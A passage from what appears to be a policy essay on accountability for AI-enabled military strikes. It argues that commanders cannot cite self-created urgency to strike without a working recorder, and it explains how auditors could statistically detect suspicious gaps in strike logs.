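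A force should not be able to cite urgency it created itself as a reason to strike without a working recorder. Human Rights Watch argues that a party that shortens its own time for verification by choosing an AI-enabled method cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. The same reasoning applies to logging. If a headquarters has long known about a warehouse but leaves the review until ten minutes before launch, it can wait for the recorder to restart.

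Permitting release when the recorder fails works only if fault reports are hard to abuse. An auditor cannot identify a false report on its own, but can look for an excess of unlogged strikes. If a recorder is down 0.1% of the time and its faults are unrelated to strikes, about one strike in every 1,000 should lack a log. The probability of five or more in 1,000 strikes by chance is less than one in 250. Heavy fighting could still explain such an excess, since it causes both strikes and damage. The auditor would need the recorder's fault history, the repair records and the logs of neighbouring consoles to tell whether the equipment broke down or somebody switched it off.
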